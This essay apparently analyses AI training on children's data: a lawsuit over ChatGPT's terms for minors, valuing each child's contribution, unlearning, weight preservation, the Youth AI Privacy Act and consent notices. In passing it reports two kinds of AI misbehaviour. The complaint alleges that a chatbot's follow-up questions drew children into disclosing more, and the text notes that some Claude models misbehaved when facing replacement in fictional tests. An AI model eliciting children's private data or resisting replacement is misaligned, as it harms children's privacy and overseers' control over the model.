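The mother is suing on behalf of her 12-year-old daughter and 16-year-old son, who both began using ChatGPT in early 2026. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Hawaii Mother Sues OpenAI Over Children's Data* that the girl first asked about dinner and homework. Later she shared selfies because she was worried about acne, and asked what a normal weight was for her age. Her brother asked for relationship advice and uploaded photos of himself and his surroundings. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT's memory and follow-up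 questions encouraged children to reveal more and more, and that OpenAI used what they revealed to train its models.

OpenAI's terms exclude children under 13 and require a parent's consent for anyone under 18. But according to the complaint, a child can open an account by giving a name, claiming to be at least 13 and clicking "Continue", and OpenAI does not contact the parents. The plaintiffs' legal argument has three steps:

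1. Under section 1568.5 of California's Civil Code, a minor's statement that a parent has consented "shall not be considered to be consent". The click therefore does not show that any parent agreed.
2. Under section 6701 of the state's Family Code, a minor cannot delegate a power, or make a contract about personal property that is not in her immediate possession or control. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI's terms fall under this section and are void.
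3. If the terms are void, so is the clause that sends disputes to arbitration, and OpenAI took the children's data without valid permission.

If the plaintiffs are right, a child does not have to disaffirm the terms, because a void contract never binds anyone. The plaintiffs also argue that the age the child typed in makes no difference.

The step about property looks the weakest. A court might doubt that chats are personal property, or find that a girl controls a message while she is typing it. The plaintiffs could reply that the terms also cover messages she has not written yet and those already on OpenAI's servers. Their point about parental consent seems stronger, but proving that no parent agreed would not by itself establish that OpenAI owes the children money. In the complaint, the plaintiffs say they are the first to ask California courts to apply these laws to an AI company.

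OpenAI would lose an important defence if the terms were void. In a different privacy case, it argued in August 2026 that a user's claims failed because she had consented to its terms and privacy policy, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026).

The day after the mother sued, eight states filed their own lawsuits against OpenAI. These mainly concern claims that its products were safe, but they also accuse the company of using children's data without proper consent (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Maxwell reports that OpenAI disagreed with the states' allegations and pointed to the protections in its version of ChatGPT for teenagers. No answer from OpenAI or ruling in the mother's case appears to have been reported since.

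The proposed class includes everyone in the United States who accepted the terms while under 18 and has given ChatGPT at least one token of data since November 2022. Someone who was 17 that month is an adult now, so the case also covers adults who, like Hanna, object to what happened to their data when they were minors. Hanna's claim would be harder to win, because her father had linked their accounts and left training on. The chatbot company could argue that he had consented, though she could reply that leaving a default setting unchanged isn't consent.

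### Grapes, wine and what money can repair

The plaintiffs want the court to declare the terms void and to award them restitution, OpenAI's profits from the data and punitive damages. Bot Mutiny mentions no request to delete a model. The plaintiffs' most unusual demand is for "an equity stake in OpenAI, or the cash value thereof". They value the company at more than $1 trillion in their complaint, and compare the children's data to stolen grapes, whose owner can claim the value of the wine if the thief turns them into wine.

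The comparison explains why a single chat, which has hardly any market price, could support a large claim. A thief should not keep the profit merely because the raw material was cheap. However, ChatGPT's value also comes from computer chips, engineers' work and text by millions of other people. Someone whose chats contributed a tiny part of that value could hardly claim all of it, just as a grower who supplied a tiny part of the grapes could hardly demand all the wine.

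The comparison also depends on the grapes being stolen. If Hanna's parents had the right to give them away, she has no claim to wine the company made before she objected. But the company may keep using the model for years after she withdraws consent, and she could argue that it should pay for that use. IPWatchdog's *Class Action Suit Against OpenAI Underscores Valuable Property Right Consumers Hold* (2023) discussed an earlier lawsuit by 16 people and suggested that a court could order OpenAI to pay consumers a "data dividend" for the period in which it misused their data. Applying this idea to withdrawn consent would require a new rule, since running the model may still be lawful. Such a rule would at least give companies a reason to replace old models sooner.

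Making a company pay can take away its unfair gain and show that it should have asked for consent. The money can also compensate someone for a specific loss, such as the cost of moving school after classmates extracted her private messages from a chatbot. But payment does not remove the messages from the model's weights, and a classmate can still ask the chatbot about them after she is paid. A company should therefore not be able to pay to leave recoverable data in its model.

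Money doesn't help much either if she objected to taking part at all. Equity might even be worse for her than cash, because she would profit whenever the company did.

### Measuring a child's share

The complaint proposes to set each child's award in proportion to the number of tokens she contributed. In simplified form,

her payment = total award × (her tokens ÷ all the children's tokens)

Suppose ten million children together typed 2 trillion tokens, Hanna typed 400,000 of them, and the court decided that the children's data accounted for 0.1 percent of a company worth $1 trillion. The total award would be $1 billion, and Hanna's payment would be

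$1 billion × (400,000 ÷ 2 trillion) = $200

If the court attributed 1 percent of the company's value to children's data, she would get $2,000, and at 0.001 percent she would get $2. That percentage is hard to determine, but dividing the money among the children is easy because the company has logs of what each child typed.

Tokens are also a crude measure because they do not reflect how sensitive the text is. A boy who pastes in a novel for a school essay contributes far more tokens than a girl who describes her eating disorder in three sentences. The proposed class includes anyone who provided a single token, even though some chats may never have entered a training set.

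A developer could instead measure how much a child's data improved the model by training it with and without her chats. For one teenager among millions, the difference would usually be too small to detect, so she would get nothing. This method is unfair when several people contribute much the same thing. Suppose two teenagers both chat in Faroese, and either one's chats alone would add $100 to the model's value. If the developer removes one teenager's chats, the model is just as good because it still has the other's, so each appears to have contributed nothing, although together they contributed $100.

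The Shapley value, a method from game theory, corrects this. It imagines adding people's data one at a time and averages each person's contribution over every possible order. Whichever teenager comes first adds $100 and the other adds nothing, so each gets

($100 + $0) ÷ 2 = $50

That seems fair, but it is far too expensive to calculate exactly. For only 20 children, the developer would have to train and test about a million models, one for each possible group of the children. It could estimate the values from a sample of these groups, but even a few extra training runs would cost a lot for a large chatbot.

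Another option is to pay what the company would have paid to license similar chats. That is much simpler, but a company could then take the data first and, if caught, pay no more than an honest competitor. A flat sum for every child makes more sense if the main wrong is that nobody asked the parents, because that wrong is the same however many messages the child typed. Children whose private information can be recovered from the model should get more, based on the harm rather than the number of tokens.

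Any payment should go to the child, and a court could have it held until she is an adult. If companies paid parents for agreeing to training, parents who needed the money would find it harder to refuse, and the privacy they gave up would be their children's.

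## Exclusion, delay and notice before training begins

Unlearning, deletion orders and compensation all come after training. A developer has more options before training, and a child may need them, because the developer may have built several later models on the one trained on the child's data by the time the child is old enough to object.

### From a recording in 2026 to a withdrawal in 2036

Suppose Hanna's older brother Emil is eight in 2026 and reads aloud to a storybook app. His parents agree that the company may train speech recognition models on the recordings. Over the next ten years, the company does the following:

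| Year | Emil's age | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8 | Adds his recordings to its dataset |
| 2027 | 9 | Trains its first model on the dataset, starting from random weights |
| 2028 | 10 | Distils the 2027 model into a smaller one for phones |
| 2029 | 11 | Trains the 2027 model further on new recordings and sells the result as a new version |
| 2030 | 12 | Takes the 2027 model out of service |
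| 2033 | 15 | Trains a new model from random weights on the whole dataset, using transcripts that the 2029 model wrote, and retires the older models |
| 2036 | 18 | Receives Emil's withdrawal |

The dates are invented, but three years is a long time for a chatbot to stay in service. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives that model's retirement date as 5 January 2026, less than two years after its release. Developers retire models partly because the cost of keeping them available grows with the number of models. A speech model inside a toy or a medical device could last much longer, because it doesn't take up space on the developer's servers.

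By 2036, Emil gains nothing from a promise to switch off the 2027 model. His withdrawal mainly affects the recordings the company still has and the later models it built from the 2027 model.

The 2029 model started from the 2027 model's weights, so it inherited any effect his recordings had on them. Later training may have overwritten some of this. Hayes and colleagues found in their membership tests that documents from late in training were easier to detect than earlier ones, which suggests that traces of a document fade as training continues. But those tests covered single training runs, so they can't show how much would remain after several generations of models.

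The phone model learned from the 2027 model by distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. For each input x, the student's error is

−Σ p_teacher(y | x) log p_student(y | x)

where the sum covers every possible output y. The error is smallest when the student gives each output the same probability as the teacher does. The company can use other children's recordings as the inputs, and the student will still pick up some of what the teacher learned from Emil. It probably picks up the teacher's general skill with children's voices more than anything particular to him, unless the inputs resemble his recordings.

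The 2033 model started from random weights, but it trained directly on Emil's recordings because they were still in the dataset. It also trained on transcripts written by the 2029 model. If the company deletes the recordings in 2036 and trains its next model from random weights, any trace of him in that model could come only from the transcripts, and it would probably be very faint.

To work this out, the company needs a record of each model's training data, its starting weights and any other models whose outputs it learned from. This record is easy to keep from the start but may be impossible to reconstruct in 2036, when the engineers who built the first model have left.

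### Released and preserved weights

Publishing the weights makes withdrawal much harder. If the company releases the 2027 model for anyone to download, other developers can fine-tune it, distil it and publish the results. In 2036 the company can take down its own copy and ask others to do the same, but it may not know who has copies. Publishing the weights therefore takes away part of Emil's choice nine years before he can make it. A company that trains on recognisable data about children should keep the weights private, as the Texas hospital team did, unless it has strong evidence that nobody can recover the data from the weights.

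A company may also keep a model after retiring it. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to preserve the weights of every model the company releases publicly or uses heavily itself, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic's reasons are that it wants researchers to be able to study old models, that some users are attached to particular ones, and that some Claude models misbehaved when they faced replacement in fictional test scenarios. Its most speculative reason is that models might have morally relevant preferences about being retired.

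Anthropic's commitment to preserve retired models has no stated exception for those that contain personal data, although a court order would presumably override it. Anthropic also hopes to make past models publicly available again, according to its *Model deprecations*. For someone who withdraws consent, a model's retirement is therefore closer to storage than to destruction.

An archived model that nobody can query poses little danger to Emil, and there are good research reasons to keep it. But storing personal data counts as processing it under the GDPR, so if his data can be recovered from the weights, the company needs a legal basis even for the archive. A reasonable rule would let a company keep the archived model for research under tight access controls, but require it to deal with all consent withdrawals made since the model was retired before it reopens the model to the public or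 trains another model from it.

### Leaving children's data out

The surest way to protect children's data is never to train on it. Some large companies say they leave out minors' accounts, at least in Europe. Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it planned to train on public content shared by adults on Facebook and Instagram, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta to report to DPC on AI-model training* (2025). LinkedIn improved its measures to keep the data of users under 18 out of training, according to the DPC's *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025). The DPC added that it had not approved the training or found it compliant. OpenAI, by contrast, leaves training on by default for teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's.

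Excluding minors' accounts from training data doesn't exclude everything that shows minors. If a father posts a public photo of his son's birthday party, it counts as content shared by an adult. To exclude the photo, a company would have to check adults' posts for children.

Web scraping has the same problem. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a July 2026 draft for public consultation, suggest that developers filter out some categories of data and skip websites that by their nature contain certain types of data. A developer could apply this to school websites and family blogs. That would have excluded some of the photos of Brazilian and Australian children that Human Rights Watch found in LAION-5B, but it would not exclude a newspaper photo with a child in the background.

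Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has an unusually good view of what companies do because it is the lead EU regulator for many of the largest, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its report *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) draws on its dealings with companies over about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, and has a section on AI and children. In its announcement of the report, the DPC (2026) listed the protection of children among the areas where it had secured "significant improvements". The announcement doesn't describe these improvements, so LinkedIn's changes are a better guide to what the regulator can achieve. The DPC secured those changes by reviewing LinkedIn's plans for months before training began, when leaving data out was still easy.

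On 4 December 2026 the regulator announced a broader exclusion. Several companies had planned to train on private messages and emails that their AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) could read, but they have committed not to, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI* (2026). The regulator was concerned about people who write to someone with an agent and don't know that it can read their messages. The statement doesn't mention children, but the same concern applies to a girl who texts her father about a bad day at school without knowing that his agent can read the message. The commitment protects her without requiring anyone to check her age.

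### The Youth AI Privacy Act

Senator Ed Markey introduced the *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026. As introduced, the bill would ban a company that knows a chatbot user is under 18 from training on the user's personal data or passing it to anyone else for training. A company would also be treated as knowing if it should have realised this from the circumstances, for example because the user keeps mentioning eighth-grade homework. The only exceptions to the training ban are for finding and addressing risks of harm to users.

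The bill goes well beyond COPPA by banning training on a teenager's chats even with a parent's consent. If Hanna's father left the training setting on, the company would still have to leave her chats out.

It also covers only chatbots, so the baby camera and the hospital model fall outside it. It excludes most publicly available information, including a family blog that anyone can read, but a post restricted to friends doesn't count as public.

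The bill is also unclear about what happens when a minor turns eighteen. Read literally, the training ban protects a person's data only while she is a minor, so a company could store Hanna's chats and train on them the day after her eighteenth birthday. But under another clause, once the FTC has written the necessary regulations, companies could handle what minors type only to reply during the current session or to deal with risks of harm, which arguably rules out storing the chats for later training.

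The Senate Commerce Committee approved an amended version of the Youth AI Privacy Act on 5 August 2026, unanimously according to Straight Arrow's *The privacy paradox*. EPIC, a privacy group that had endorsed the bill, reports in *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) that the committee removed individuals' right to sue companies and weakened or removed some other provisions. FastDemocracy's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) lists the committee's approval as the latest action. Unless both houses pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

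The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes the bill. Daly (2026), in *The Youth AI Privacy Act's Privacy Paradox*, argues that it would lead to more data collection because it protects only some users. To treat minors differently, a company has to know which users are minors, so it might ask everyone for an identity document or a face scan. The company could then hold sensitive records about all its users.

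The risk of misjudging someone's age is a serious objection to rules that keep minors out of a service or change what they see, because a mistake affects the person misjudged. It is a weaker objection to the ban on training, because an adult loses nothing if a company mistakes her for a teenager and leaves her chats out of training. The company can therefore use a rough estimate of age and exclude anyone who might be a minor.

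Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 10 million are minors. An age estimate that catches 90 percent of minors and wrongly flags 5 percent of adults would miss 1 million minors and exclude 4.5 million adults. A stricter cutoff that catches 99 percent of minors but flags 30 percent of adults would miss only 100,000 minors and exclude 27 million adults. The company could still train on the chats of 63 million adults without checking anyone's passport. Estimating age is also intrusive, because it requires analysing what people type, but it uses data the company already has.

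A company could avoid even that by training only on the chats of people who opt in and confirm that they are adults. Some teenagers would lie, but those who never open the settings would be left out of training, unlike when it is on by default.

### What children lose when models don't learn from them

Excluding children's data from training disadvantages children themselves. A resting heart rate of 140 beats per minute is normal in a newborn but worrying in an adult, so a monitor trained only on adult data would sound the alarm for healthy babies. Already, few of the AI medical devices approved in the United States are labelled for children.

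Speech recognisers trained mainly on adults also make more mistakes with children. Children have shorter vocal tracts, so their voices resonate at higher frequencies, and young readers hesitate, start again and mispronounce words. If Emil reads a sentence correctly and the app marks it wrong, he may stop trusting the app or his own reading. Children with a stammer or a regional accent would probably have the most trouble.

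The bill's exceptions don't fully solve this. A chatbot company could presumably use teenagers' chats to improve how it detects messages about suicide, because that addresses a risk of harm. It would be harder to argue that misunderstanding a child's pronunciation is the same kind of harm.

Developers can replace some of the missing data with synthetic data, which the EDPB suggests considering before collecting personal data. But a program that generates realistic children's voices itself needs data on what children sound like. A better source is a smaller set of recordings of children who agreed to take part and whose parents agreed specifically to training. Recordings from a few hundred volunteers could be quite useful for adapting a speech model that already works for adults. The same volunteers could not supply enough text for a general chatbot, but a chatbot can learn most of what it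 needs from adults.

The case for excluding children's data is strongest for general products, which gain little from any child's data, and weakest for medical and educational tools that would work poorly for children without it.

### Waiting until the child can decide

A company could instead store Emil's recordings unused and ask him in 2036. This protects his choice completely, because no model will have been trained on the recordings by then. If he says no, the company only has to delete the files.

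Waiting for children to decide at eighteen means a long delay and probably a small dataset. If the company records 10,000 eight-year-olds in 2026 and 24 percent agree at eighteen, as in the Bristol study's request for health records, it can use recordings from only 2,400 people, and not before 2036. It could not use newborns' data until 2044. All these children would be adults before the model could benefit them. Hospital records might also describe treatments that doctors had abandoned by then.

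Waiting also creates a privacy risk. The company has to keep recognisable recordings for ten years, with up-to-date contact details for each child, and a burglar or hacker can steal the recordings even if no model has trained on them. In the United States, limits on keeping children's data would make this hard for an app to justify. If the only reason to keep a recording is that the child might agree to training in ten years, deleting it is usually kinder.

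Delay makes more sense for data that an institution keeps anyway. A hospital stores a child's records for her treatment, so it can hold them back from commercial training until she is eighteen without collecting anything extra. For its own pediatric research, where waiting would harm sick children, the hospital can use the records now and then, under a thick opt-out, write to her when she turns eighteen.

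A developer can also delay only the steps that are hardest to reverse. The storybook company could train a private model on Emil's recordings in 2027 but wait for his agreement before publishing its weights or using it to train other models. Even a six-month wait before training on new recordings would let parents who change their minds in the first few weeks withdraw before the recordings affect the model's weights.

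### Models with an end date

Another way to use children's data now and still leave them a choice is to decide in advance when the model will end. The company would delete its weights before the children grow up, along with any models it had trained from those weights or outputs. The longest the model can last, in years, is

18 − the age of the oldest child in the data

A model trained only on Emil's age group could run for ten years. If the oldest reader in the dataset is 12, the limit is six years. A chatbot trained on the conversations of 17-year-olds would have to be retired within a year. This policy therefore suits young children's data much better than teenagers'.

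For young children, the policy may be only a small burden, since the company in the example retired its 2027 model after three years anyway. But the company gives up the right to build on that model, so it has to start each new model from weights that no child's data has influenced. Starting over this way is affordable for a small speech model but very expensive for a large chatbot. The company also couldn't publish the weights or promise to preserve them forever.

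The great advantage of an end date is that Emil doesn't have to do anything. Even if he never learns that the app trained on his voice, the model will be gone by his birthday. But it doesn't protect him while he is still a child, so the company would still have to test whether anyone could extract his recordings during that time.

If a company wants to keep a model in use for a long time, it can keep the influence of children's data separable, for instance in shards grouped by birth year or in a removable expert like those in FlexOlmo. It then has to be careful about distillation, because deleting the removable part won't change a student model that has already learned from the complete model.

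### Telling parents the truth

Plain notice requires developers to give up much less than these policies do, and regulators have already shown what it can look like. LinkedIn began training on European users' data on 3 November 2025, and Luxembourg's data protection authority (CNPD) advised people who wanted to object to do so before that date. CNPD's *LinkedIn and your data* (2025) explains that the system would afterwards be unable to "unlearn" data it had already used. Digital Watch's *LinkedIn default AI data sharing faces Dutch privacy watchdog scrutiny* reports a similar warning from the deputy chair of the Dutch regulator. The warning is right as advice to someone deciding whether to object now or later, though it is too strong if taken literally, since a company can retrain a model without the data.

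The Irish regulator has told companies that "no amount of post-processing transparency" relieves them of their legal duty to inform people beforehand (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*). It also warned them against notices that are hard to find or not directed at users. The storybook company therefore couldn't make up for a vague form in 2026 by sending Emil a frank letter in 2036.

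A truthful consent form for the app might read:

> If you agree, we will use your child's recordings to train our speech recognition models. You or your child can withdraw at any time. We will then delete the recordings and leave them out of new training, but we may not be able to remove their effect on models we have already trained, and we may use those models to build later ones. The app works the same if you say no.

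If the company plans to publish the weights, the form should also say that the company can't recall copies other people have downloaded. Every sentence in the form has to be true, so a company that makes the app worse for families who refuse, or that has no way to find one child's recordings, can't honestly use it.

Some parents who would have accepted a vaguer form will refuse this one, which is a good reason to use it. But many won't read it, and those who do still can't know what the company will build in 2033. Notice also doesn't help a child whose photo is scraped from a blog. The EDPB accepts that a developer may not have to inform people individually if that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

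Honest notice may protect the company more than the child, since it makes a deception charge unlikely and lets the company train on as much data as parents allow. Notice should therefore accompany the other policies, not replace them.

The form is also written only for the parents. At eight, Emil could understand a simpler version, such as "We use your voice to teach a computer, and the computer might not be able to forget it." The company should ask for his agreement too, and keep both versions where he can find them when he takes over the account.
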